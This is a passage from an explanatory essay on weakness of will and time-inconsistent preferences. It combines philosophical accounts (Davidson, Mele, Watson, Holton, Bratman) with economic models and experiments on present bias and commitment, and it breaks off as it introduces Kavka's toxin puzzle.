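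Treating every intention as a judgment that something is better also raises a problem. In an example Henden takes from Bratman, a man can stop at either of two bookshops after work and thinks them equally good. He can decide on one without judging it better, just as Ana could choose between two jobs she cannot rank. If intentions don't require such a judgment, Sam can intend to drink without judging that drinking is better. Henden suggests that the conclusion that settles what to do may be only that an action is good enough. Sam could then conclude that another glass is worth having without contradicting his judgment that abstaining is better.

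All of this assumes that Sam's friend should believe him. Tenenbaum asks why a person's words should be better evidence of his judgment than his actions. Perhaps Sam changes his mind each time he reaches for the glass and changes it back afterwards. The psychologist George Ainslie's work on how people discount future rewards suggests that preferences do shift like this as a reward gets close.

Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told her scandalous stories about the client's marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to the client and could end her own career, and she has often resisted the temptation. At a party she tells one, and she regrets it immediately. If she changed her mind for a moment, she gave up a stable and well-founded judgment for reasons she could easily see were bad, then returned to it without learning anything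 new. That would be no less irrational than acting against her judgment. Tenenbaum thinks it is simpler to say she acted akratically.

This makes akrasia a reasonable explanation but does not prove it. People can change their minds irrationally, and if the closeness of a reward regularly changes what they prefer, a brief reversal at a party would not be surprising. Still, the lawyer's case suggests that Ana's friends have good grounds to believe she still thinks running is best if she has held that view for months, can explain why, and starts to regret staying in before anything new has happened. Their grounds are much weaker if she first mentions running when someone asks why she is at home.

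### Wanting something more than it is worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that how strongly a desire motivates an agent can be out of line with her evaluation of what she desires. This can happen when a reward seems close and so attracts her more strongly than she thinks it deserves.

Suppose Ana rates the run 8 out of 10 and the sofa 5, but feels a pull of 6 toward the run and 9 toward the sofa. She judges running better but wants more to stay on the sofa, so P2 is false. She then does what she most wants, as P1 predicts. This account also answers Socrates, because a near pleasure can pull too hard even on someone who has measured it correctly. The philosopher Michael Stocker makes the related point that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are motivated to do what they value.

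Mele thinks judgment and action are connected, and he warns against denying the connection just to make room for akrasia. He only needs it to fail sometimes. He can therefore believe what Sam says, whereas Davidson cannot.

If Mele is right, Ana's friends learn more about what she wanted most than about what she judged best when they find her on the sofa, but they can still learn something about her judgment. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that she judges running best tonight. They expect a 30% chance that she stays home if she does, and a 95% chance if she doesn't. After they find her at home, the chance that she judged running best falls to about 56%, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.19) ≈ 0.56. On Hare's view, it would fall to zero, as long as she was able to go.

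### Akrasia or compulsion?

An agent may not be free when her desire is much stronger than she thinks it should be. Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum raise this worry about accounts like Mele's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who is horrified at the idea of doing something but finds herself doing it anyway. She seems to be at the mercy of a force alien to her. If so, her action is compelled rather than akratic.

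In *Skepticism About Weakness of Will* (1977), Watson accepts that people intentionally act against their better judgment but denies that they do so freely. His reasoning, as the shorter encyclopedia article explains it, starts with the question of why Ana didn't resist the sofa if she could have.

Watson asks why someone gives in to a desire that she judges she should resist. If she chose not to resist, he thinks she had changed her judgment, so she was reckless, not akratic. If she didn't try hard enough because she thought the effort wasn't worth it, she had also changed her judgment. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she made a different kind of mistake. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist.

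On Watson's view, weak people and compulsive people are equally unfree when they act, but normal self-control would have been enough to resist the weak person's desire and not the compulsive person's. Watson can still blame Ana for failing earlier to develop normal self-control, as she could and should have done, rather than for a free choice this evening.

Watson's argument assumes that choice follows better judgment, which his opponents deny. If Ana can judge that running is better and choose the sofa, she can also judge that resisting is better and choose not to resist, without changing her mind in either case. Smith separates weakness from compulsion differently. The weak person has the capacity to bring her desires into line with her judgment but doesn't use it, while the compulsive person lacks that capacity. This seems closer to how people ordinarily think about cases like Ana's, but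 it doesn't explain why she failed to use her capacity tonight when she used it last Tuesday.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside. If a friend rings the bell and Ana comes out for a run at once, she could resist the pull of the sofa in at least some circumstances. But Watson could say that she needed the friend because her own self-control was too weak. Whoever is right, the friend has learned that ringing the bell may get Ana out next week too.

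A person's motive may be a better clue to whether an action is compulsive. August Gorman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, builds on Watson's observation that people usually act on a desire in order to satisfy it, but act compulsively just to get rid of it. Someone with Tourette syndrome, for example, may experience an urge as little more than noise. Gorman doesn't think this sharply separates the two kinds of action, because it can be unclear how far such actions are the person's own.

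Philosophers disagree about addiction for similar reasons. Nick Heather treats it as a special kind of akrasia, in which people consistently act against both their present judgment and their earlier resolutions. Henden disagrees, pointing out that addicts often take drugs out of habit, even when they don't enjoy them, and that many make an effort to stop that would normally be enough. On either account, someone can use a drug every day for years and sincerely judge that it would be better not to. Repeated use alone therefore doesn't show that the person's stated judgment is insincere, though it makes further use easy to predict.

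### Schapiro and the abandoned post

Tamar Schapiro (2021; summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) argues that a weak-willed agent gives up the role of deliberator, and thinks it is wrong to look for a mistake in the agent's deliberation.

On Schapiro's account, an inclination engages an instinctive part of a person, which she calls the "inner animal", before the person has decided anything. The person must then decide what to make of the inclination. If Ana feels like staying in, she could take that into account, decide to rest tonight and run tomorrow, and take responsibility for that decision. Or she can let the inclination carry her along as though she were only her inner animal. Schapiro regards this as bad faith, because Ana is never only her inner animal and cannot escape having to decide.

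This describes some evenings on the sofa very well. Ana just watches one episode after another and never weighs the run against staying on the sofa. It is less convincing for Tenenbaum's lawyer, who has to pick her moment and tell her story well, or for Austin's diner, who helps himself with finesse, because both seem to be exercising their agency rather than abandoning it.

Schapiro thinks that giving way to an inclination like this does not engage the will, and arguably isn't action at all. If it isn't action, it doesn't fit the definition of akrasia as free, intentional action against one's better judgment. An observer who accepts her account should be careful about treating Ana's evening as a choice. Ana's friends can learn from it what she feels like doing when she leaves the matter undecided, but not how she ranks health and rest.

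### When the judgment is wrong

Several philosophers argue that when people act against their better judgment, the judgment can be the mistake and the action the better guide to what they value. Aristotle mentions an example from Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*. Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus doesn't go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle says Neoptolemus deserves praise for this, and that if incontinence can mean abandoning any opinion, some incontinence is good.

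The best-known modern example is Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn. Huck believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because Jim is Miss Watson's property, but he fails to do it. In *Is Akratic Action Always Irrational?* (1990), the philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that an agent like Huck may be doing what he has most reason to do, even though he believes otherwise. Huck's judgment gives great weight to property rights and ignores, among other things, his affection for Jim. When he acts, he responds to reasons that he fails to recognise when he thinks about what he ought to do.

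In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. As the programme goes on, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to continue. Yet she has very good reasons to leave, since her talents don't suit a career in chemistry and she is very different from the students who are thriving. If she impulsively quits because of how she feels, she acts against her better judgment, but Arpaly thinks she acts rationally. Arpaly considers an agent's best judgment "just another belief", and leaving fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying does, even if she can't make sense of it herself.

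Defenders of the traditional view can admit that Emily is better off outside chemistry but still object to how she gets there. On their view, she ignored her own conclusion about what her reasons support, so her practical reasoning went wrong, however well things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McIntyre later criticised her own earlier neglect of this procedural side of rationality.

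The two sides may be judging different things. Emily's decision can respond well to her reasons and still show a failure in how she manages herself. If she regularly ignored her conclusions, she would sometimes be lucky, as she is here, but she would also abandon many good plans. Whether quitting fits the rest of her life is better evidence of what she values than whether she followed the right procedure.

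Tenenbaum has a different doubt, about whether Huck is akratic at all. Huck says that he ought to turn Jim in, but he chooses the right action for the right reasons, so he may never have judged, all things considered, that turning Jim in was better. Even if Twain had written that Huck did judge this, the doubt would remain, because it isn't clear that the description makes sense. Emily is a harder case for Tenenbaum, because she has reconsidered her decision repeatedly and always reached the same verdict. The stability that makes akrasia the best explanation of the lawyer's gossip also suggests that Emily sincerely thinks she should stay.

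But a stable judgment may still be a poor summary of the agent's values. Emily leaves out the same evidence every time she reconsiders, so her verdict could remain unchanged for years without becoming more accurate. If Ana decides every evening that she ought to run, without considering that she is exhausted and sees her children only after work, then staying in may serve her values better than running would. Her friends could not tell this just from her staying in. They would need to know whether she is later glad of those evenings, and whether she still thinks she ought to run once someone has pointed out what she was ignoring.

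An observer who relies on what Emily says will expect her to finish her PhD in chemistry, while one who gives more weight to her mood will think her more likely to leave. If she quits, the first observer may conclude that she gave up on something she valued, when chemistry may never have suited what she cared about.

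## Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

Tenenbaum's lawyer either gossiped against her judgment or changed her mind at the party and changed it back afterwards. Economists have mostly built their models on the second possibility. In these models, the Ana who keeps putting off her run does what she prefers at every moment. Economists call preferences like hers time-inconsistent, because her ranking of the same two options changes as they get closer, even if she learns nothing new about either.

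### Why a plan can lose its appeal

The economist Strotz (1956) concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who has picked the best spending plan for the years ahead generally won't follow it if she is free to reconsider, even when her desires and means turn out just as she expected.

Whether people keep to their plans depends on why they give future pleasures less weight. Strotz imagines drinking champagne next September 26. If he cares about the date because it is his birthday, the champagne matters to him as much in March as in August. If he discounts it because the date is far away, it matters more to him as the date approaches, and this can lead him to change his plan.

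Discounting delayed rewards does not make preferences reverse if the discount rate is constant. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ, so a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away is worth *A*·δ^*D* now. Suppose Ana can have 50 in *D* days or 100 three days after that. She compares 50·δ^*D* with 100·δ^(*D*+3), and the factor δ^*D* cancels out. She therefore prefers the 100 if δ³ is greater than ½, which means a δ above about 0.79, whether the 50 is a year away or available immediately.

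Strotz proved that this is the only kind of discounting by distance in time that guarantees consistency. As time passes, the weights on all the remaining dates must grow by the same factor. Otherwise their relative importance changes, and so does the best plan. He saw no reason to expect people to discount this way naturally. He supposed that most are born giving too much weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently.

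People who have not learned to discount the future consistently tend to put off self-denial. They plan to start saving next month, or to give up smoking after the weekend. Strotz noticed that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which he thought would attract men who wanted the security of the army but did not want to begin serving immediately.

### Hyperbolic discounting

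Strotz did not commit himself to a particular formula. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, proposed one. He credited Strotz with the only detailed modern analysis of the problem and combined it with results from animal laboratories. Richard Herrnstein had found that animals with two sources of reward divide their choices between them in proportion to how large, frequent and immediate the rewards are. If this also holds for single choices, the value of a reward should be inversely proportional to its delay. The most common version of the formula is

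V = A / (1 + kD)

where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple, the choice between 50 and 100 three days later looks like this:

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 now | Value of the 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days before the smaller reward is due, Ana clearly prefers the larger one. She values the two equally when the smaller one is two days away, and after that she prefers the smaller one. The larger reward always takes three days longer to arrive, but the extra wait matters much more near the end. It raises the number she divides the reward by from 11 to 14 when the smaller reward is ten days away, and from 1 to 4 on the day the smaller reward is due.

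*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews evidence that hyperbolic curves fit people's choices better than exponential ones, and that both people and pigeons switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the smaller one gets close. Pigeons will also peck a key whose only effect is to stop the tempting option from being offered later. Cultural norms or hints from the experimenter are unlikely to explain this behaviour.

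Some of the human evidence is less direct. Ainslie mentions people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern, but nobody waited three years to see whether the same people would change their minds. They might have chosen the earlier $50 because they expected to need money that year.

### Present bias and the forecast that fails

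Hyperbolas are awkward to work with mathematically, so most economists use a simpler substitute. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), borrowed it from a model of how much one generation cares about the next. At time *t*, the agent maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

where *u* is how good each period is for the agent. The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount. The new factor, β, marks down everything later than now by the same proportion. If β is 1, nothing is left but exponential discounting, and if it is below 1, the agent is present-biased.

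Laibson illustrates the function with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. If Ana has these parameters and each period is a day, on Monday she gives Friday 99% of the weight she gives Thursday. On Thursday, she gives Friday only about 59% of Thursday's weight (0.6 × 0.99), so the way she planned on Monday to divide effort between the two days will look wrong to her.

Suppose Ana has to fill in a tedious form. Filling it in loses her 10 units of utility that day and gains her 12 the next. Let β be 0.75 and δ be 1. On Tuesday, the loss and the gain from doing it on Wednesday are both in the future, so β applies to both. The task is worth 0.75 × (12 − 10) = 1.5, so she plans to do it. On Wednesday the loss is immediate, and β applies only to the gain. The task is now worth 0.75 × 12 − 10 = −1, and she doesn't do it.

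Her prediction on Tuesday depends on her believed present bias (β̂), the bias she expects to have on Wednesday. She expects the task to be worth 12β̂ − 10 to her then, which is positive if β̂ is above about 0.83. If she is naive (β̂ = 1), she expects it to be worth 2 and sincerely says she will do it. If she is sophisticated (β̂ = 0.75), she correctly expects −1 and knows on Tuesday that her plan will fail.

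Ana may also be only partly aware of her bias. With β̂ = 0.9, she allows for some of it but still wrongly forecasts that she will fill in the form. With β̂ = 0.8, she also underestimates her bias, but her forecast is correct. A fairly small difference in self-knowledge can therefore determine whether she accurately predicts what she will do, even though she is equally honest in both cases.

If she is naive, she can put the form off indefinitely. On Wednesday, doing it on Thursday looks worth 1.5, the same value she gave on Tuesday to doing it on Wednesday. She puts it off again, and each evening she sincerely intends to do it the next day. Strotz called this the "mañana effect".

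Ainslie objects that β favours only immediate rewards. In the $50 example, people preferred the smaller reward even though it was a year away, when β should have discounted both options equally. Some economists attribute the special pull of immediate rewards to appetite or emotion, but Ainslie points out that procrastination involves little arousal, and that someone can spend months buying a house against her better judgment. He also thinks a true hyperbola, which stays relatively high at long delays, better explains why people keep personal rules. These are good objections to β-δ as psychology, but the simpler model may be good enough to predict whether Ana fills in the form tomorrow.

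### Measuring the bias and people's awareness of it

To measure β and β̂, a researcher needs to know what people want to do later, what they expect to do, and what they do when the time comes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, collected all three from 100 participants over seven weeks. The participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of about 0.83.

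Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants anticipated no more than 24% of their bias, measured as (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). With a β of 0.83, that puts β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. Such people would confidently promise to fill in Ana's form, but their actual bias is right at the borderline for that task, so they would break the promise if the form were slightly worse.

Cerrone and co-authors (2026) found more bias and much more awareness of it in a three-day online experiment that also used transcription work. Their estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88. The midpoints of these ranges imply that people expected a bit over 60% of their bias.

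The newer experiment was designed partly to avoid Augenblick and Rabin's assumption that people are equally biased about money and effort. But this doesn't explain the disagreement, because when Cerrone and co-authors restored the assumption, β and β̂ moved closer together, which made people look more self-aware. A more likely reason is that predicting your behaviour one or two days ahead is easier than predicting it over several weeks. The newer study is also smaller, with 80 people in the main analysis after exclusions. In a simpler analysis, the gap between expected and actual bias was not statistically significant.

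Both experiments suggest that people underestimate their bias, but their results differ on whether a typical person has a rough idea of it or hardly any. For Ana's form, a β̂ of 0.96 gives the wrong forecast, while some values between 0.80 and 0.88 give the right forecast and others the wrong one.

### Why money is a poor test

In much of the older research, people chose between sums of money, such as $50 today or a larger amount in a month. This is convenient, but β is supposed to describe how people feel about experiences like eating, resting and working, and receiving money is not that kind of experience. People can save the $50 they receive today, and they can often borrow $50 to spend now while they wait for the larger payment. If they think this way, their answers show the interest rates available to them and little about their impatience.

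They may also doubt that the experimenter will pay them in a month. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, note that present bias over money almost disappears, on average, when researchers make later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones. In their experiment, 102 participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and played parts of Tetris games. They divided this work between two dates, first a week in advance and again when the first date arrived. Participants allocated about 9% more tasks to the first date when choosing a week ahead than when choosing on the day. The same people showed almost no present bias when they divided money.

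*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which covers 86 studies, also finds present bias. It estimates β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.75 for other rewards. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.91 to 0.97 and 0.64 to 0.86, do not overlap. Present bias is stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

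Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) found a less clear difference in an earlier meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*. It covered 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide a budget between dates. The type of reward was the main source of variation, but it mattered less after the researchers corrected for selective reporting.

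The estimates for effort may also be too close to 1 because experimenters usually ask for many decisions and then pick one at random to carry out. Any one choice may have only a 10% chance of counting, and people are less tempted to avoid work that they probably won't have to do. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) compared this usual method with one in which the choice people made on the workday was certain to count. The estimate of β was 0.895 with the usual method and 0.281 with certainty. For a task to be worth doing today, its later benefit must be about 1.1 times the effort if β is 0.895, and about 3.6 times if β is 0.281.

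A β of 0.281 is so far from other estimates that it needs replicating before anyone relies on the number. The direction of the result makes sense, though, and it matters outside the laboratory because if Ana decides to stay on the sofa, she is certain to get it. A prediction of whether she will exercise is likely to be too optimistic if it uses a β estimated from choices about money.

### Paying to restrict one's own choices

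Strotz described two things a person can do if she knows she will abandon her plans. She can choose the best plan that she will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. Or she can precommit, by removing options in advance or arranging a penalty. His paper opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up and not released, even if he begs. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so.

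Laibson thought hard-to-sell assets could also serve as a form of precommitment. A pension or a house pays off over a long time but loses value if the owner tries to cash it in all at once. By his count, more than two-thirds of the domestic assets of American households in 1994 were illiquid. This is weak evidence of precommitment, since people also need somewhere to live.

An immediate penalty of more than 1 for not filling in the form would be enough to make Ana do it. On Wednesday, filling in the form is worth −1 to her, so she would rather do it than incur the penalty. On Tuesday, a sophisticated Ana would gladly agree to the penalty because she expects never to incur it, while a completely naive Ana would see no need for it.

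Ana can be hurt by being partly naive. Suppose she believes her β will be 0.8. She expects the form to feel like −0.4 on Wednesday (0.8 × 12 − 10), so she agrees to a penalty of 0.5, thinking it will be enough. On Wednesday the form feels like −1, so she leaves it undone and incurs the penalty. She would have been better off if she had known less about herself and refused the penalty. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which something like this may have happened. Low-income savers chose their own savings plans and penalties for missing payments. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

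Economists have often treated demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. Someone with consistent preferences gains nothing from a penalty, so anyone who asks for one presumably expects to need it. The best evidence against this inference is *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,248 members of a fitness facility in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Accepting the condition could never earn them more money, yet 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

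The demand for contracts to go more may not reflect widespread self-knowledge. Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27–34% accepted, which is hard to see as a strategy against laziness. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two kinds of contract or stopped paying attention, and neither explained the result. They think many people misjudge what such a contract is worth, and some may feel social pressure to accept.

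The researchers also told some members how often they had gone to the gym and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made people more aware of their bias, lowering the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, but it reduced demand for the contracts to go more often. That makes sense when the penalty is large and the future uncertain, because a member who realises how often she fails to turn up can see that she may lose the $80.

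Across the whole sample, the estimates were 0.55 for β and 0.84 for β̂, and neither was closely related to who took the contracts. The contracts did increase attendance, and members randomly assigned the offer of $80 for 12 visits went about 3.5 more times. But many people missed their targets, and others put off their visits and then crammed them in at the end. The researchers estimated that those who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of about $8, $19 and $11 on average for the three targets.

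*Working Over Time* is more encouraging, since 59% of participants wanted a device that made their earlier choices more likely to count, and those who were present-biased were the ones who chose it. But they wanted it only if it was free. Its terms were also gentler than the gym's, since at worst it held people to a division of work they had chosen themselves. Whether demand for commitment is evidence of self-knowledge probably depends on how simple the device is and what people lose if they fail. If Ana signs up for a gym contract, her friends shouldn't conclude that she understands her own weaknesses, let alone that she will go.

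### Temptation without a change of preference

Someone can want to avoid a temptation even if she expects to resist it. The β-δ model does not explain this well, because in that model an agent who will stick to her plan has no reason to restrict her options. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) offers a rival model in which the agent's preferences never change, but she has preferences about menus as well as about what she picks from them.

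In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She thinks a vegetarian dish is the better choice, but she knows that a hamburger will tempt her at noon. The value of a menu *A* is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here *u* is how good a dish is if nothing else is available, and *v* is how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the *v* of the most tempting dish minus the *v* of the dish she picks.

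Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian dish because its *u* + *v* is higher (10 against 9), but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 5, to 5. A vegetarian restaurant is worth 10, and a place that serves only hamburgers is worth 4. She would therefore go out of her way to eat at the vegetarian restaurant rather than one that serves both, even though she would order the same dish at either. If the temptation of the hamburger rises to 8, she gives in (12 against 10), and the menu with both dishes is worth 4, the same as one with only hamburgers.

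Someone who watched this woman only at lunch might see no gap between her values and her actions. He would have to watch her choose the restaurant to learn that she had struggled. Whether losing an option is good for her is also simpler to tell in this model. On Strotz's view, a rule that keeps Ana off the sofa is good for Monday's Ana and bad for Thursday's, and he compared the problem to one between different people. He suggested trusting people's judgment about trade-offs between distant dates, but worrying about those where the pleasure is immediate and the downside comes later. Gul and Pesendorfer treat Ana as one person, who is better off without the temptation.

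The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when temptation is so strong that the agent always gives in, their model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's. Bénabou and Pycia's *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* shows that Gul and Pesendorfer's general model can also describe a costly conflict between a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer inside one person. We therefore cannot tell from someone's choices alone whether she has one set of preferences or two.

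A more serious limitation of the temptation model for forecasting is that it assumes people know exactly how tempting an option will be, as the woman does when she chooses her restaurant. The model therefore cannot account for someone who sincerely but wrongly predicts that she will run on Thursday, and the experiments with transcription tasks suggest that such people are common.

### When new information explains the reversal

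Ana might cancel her Thursday run because it is raining or because work was exhausting. She did not have these reasons on Monday, so her preferences can be consistent even though her plan changed. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) argue in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that new reasons like these can also explain reversals that nearly always go in the same direction, which many researchers had treated as proof of inconsistency.

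Strack and Taubinsky's main example is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. When people chose a snack a week in advance, about 50% picked a healthy one. When they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day, only about 20% did. Strack and Taubinsky use a hypothetical case to show how people could switch like this without being impatient or weak-willed. Each person has a 20% chance of feeling stuffed on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better for them by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. A week ahead, they don't know how they will feel, so they order the healthy snack because it is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. On the day, the 80% who don't feel stuffed switch to the unhealthy snack.

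Insurance also depends on rare occasions mattering a lot, and people who never claim on a policy do not usually think they were inconsistent to buy it. Strack and Taubinsky also prove a general result for preferences with a single peak, where options get worse the further they are from the favourite. In that case, reversals rule out consistent preferences only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the opposite of the earlier one. Researchers rarely observe this. If Ana cancels three Thursdays out of four, she may just have bad luck with the weather and a great deal to gain from the runs she does go on. If she cancels every Thursday for years, news can't be the explanation, because by then she would know in advance what she was going to learn.

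Estimates of β also depend on assumptions about what people learn between planning and acting. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to split a job evenly between two dates but does, on average, 45% of it on the first. The usual assumptions about what she learns in between give a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly the work becomes more tiring. With other assumptions that fit the same data perfectly, β can be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean she is biased towards the future. The experiment with Greek letters and Tetris used a similar design, so its 9% shift is less conclusive than it seems.

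The problem is easier to solve if people put a price on their choices. Suppose the people in the snack example say how much more the healthy snack is worth to them than the unhealthy one, in money paid some time later. A week ahead, they each say 0.2. On the day, one in five says 5 and the others say −1. Most now prefer the unhealthy snack, but the average is still 0.2, whereas present bias would have changed it. Strack and Taubinsky think that the wages in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment plausibly serve as this kind of price, which makes its estimate of β more trustworthy than most.

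Prices do not rule out every explanation other than present bias. Someone who is fresh when she plans and tired when she acts can look present-biased because she is bad at imagining being tired. Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks on a later date if they had just finished some work than if they were about to start, as though they expected to be just as tired on that date. *Times Are Changing* (Zhang, 2021) randomised the state in which people made choices about effort while keeping the delays the same, and found that the inferred time preference could differ by up to 44% depending on that state.

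Ana's friends could ask her every Monday how much money, paid next month, she would want for a two-hour run that Thursday, and then ask her again on Thursday. If she asks for more on Thursdays on average over many weeks, rain and bad days at work can't fully explain the difference unless she keeps underestimating them. But if she gives her Monday answers after a restful Sunday, her friends still won't know whether she discounts the future too steeply or forgets each week what Thursday evenings are like.

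## Intentions that are dropped or never carried out

On Monday, Ana can judge that a run on Thursday would be best, and she can also decide to go. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. He answers that deliberating takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and that people need to coordinate their actions with each other and with their own other plans. Once Ana has decided to run on Thursday, she can turn down a dinner that evening and tell a friend where to meet her.

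Deciding would be of little use if people reopened the question every hour, so Bratman treats resistance to reconsideration as part of what an intention is. He imagines a person who has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert and learns on the way that they could also hear a string quartet. If they had learned that the theatre was closed, they would have to think again, because nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe is impossible for them. Learning about the quartet only gives them a possible reason to think again.

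Suppose he would get an extra $5 worth of enjoyment from the quartet, but reconsidering and rearranging his evening would be $8 worth of trouble. He would change his mind if he stopped to think, but the trouble would outweigh the gain. People rarely do this calculation. They rely on habits of reconsidering some things and not others, and Bratman thinks following such a habit is reasonable if it serves them well enough in the long run.

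Someone who knew this man's tastes but not his decision would expect to find him at the quartet, and would predict his whereabouts less accurately than someone who knew only that he had decided on the theatre.

### Weakness of will as a broken resolution

A resolution is an intention formed to withstand contrary desires the agent expects to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is a failure to keep resolutions. He imagines a man who accepts that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. In one version, the man has repeatedly vowed to stop but keeps giving in. In the other, he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop. The man is akratic in both versions, but Holton would call him weak-willed only in the first, where he breaks his vows.

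A person can also show weakness of will without acting against her judgment at the time. By Thursday, present-biased Ana thinks it better to start running on Friday, so she follows her judgment when she puts off the run. But she still shows weakness of will if she resolved on Monday to run on Thursday because she knew she would want to put it off.

People drop intentions for many reasons other than weakness of will. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a runner who breaks her leg in the morning is not weak-willed for skipping her evening run. Holton would call someone fickle for switching restaurants on a whim. If Ana gives up running because she reads an article saying it will ruin her knee, she has changed her mind, even if she should not have trusted the article. She is weak-willed only if she believed it because she wanted to stay in.

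Holton also thinks some resolutions should be broken. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, persisting would be stubborn. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. He credits Alison McIntyre with the condition about which desires count. If Ana resolves to run even when she would rather stay on the sofa, and then skips her run because she wants to see an old friend, she hasn't been weak-willed in this sense.

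McIntyre developed the account further in a 2006 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She argues that something is always wrong with weakness of will, even when the resolution was foolish, because the agent's technique for managing herself has failed. But this doesn't always make her irrational, since the thirsty man, for example, would do much worse by keeping his resolution than by breaking it.

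McIntyre also compares two ways of breaking a resolution. Ana might stay in while admitting that she ought to run, which is akrasia, or she might persuade herself that rest is better for her after all. McIntyre thinks that admitting the lapse is typically more rational, and that staying clear-headed in the face of temptation can be "a modest accomplishment". If akrasia were the more serious fault, Ana could improve her standing by inventing an excuse. Her admission is probably also a better sign for next Thursday, because she still accepts the judgment on which she would base her next resolution.

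Temptation often changes people's judgments, which creates a puzzle about strength of will. If the sofa now seems better to Ana and she runs anyway, she appears to be acting against her better judgment. Holton replies in *Rational Resolve* (2004), which he summarises in his *Bibliography*, that she can rationally decline to reconsider either what she will do or what would be best. She *would* judge the sofa better if she thought about it again, but she doesn't, so she has no new judgment to act against. She is like Bratman's theatregoer, except that by not thinking again she avoids temptation rather than inconvenience.

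Holton originally claimed that people ordinarily use "weakness of will" for broken resolutions and not for akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. Mele tested this claim with surveys and concluded that people use the term for either. Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran further experiments and concluded that neither view was quite right. People are most willing to use the term when several features are present, including akrasia and a broken resolution. Neither of these is enough alone, and the moral character of the action also makes a difference. So if a colleague calls Ana weak-willed, her friends can't tell from this whether she broke a resolution, and the colleague may partly be expressing disapproval.

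### The toxin puzzle

The intentions an agent can form are limited. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, a reliable brain scanner finds that you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and you will know whether you have been paid hours before the time to drink.

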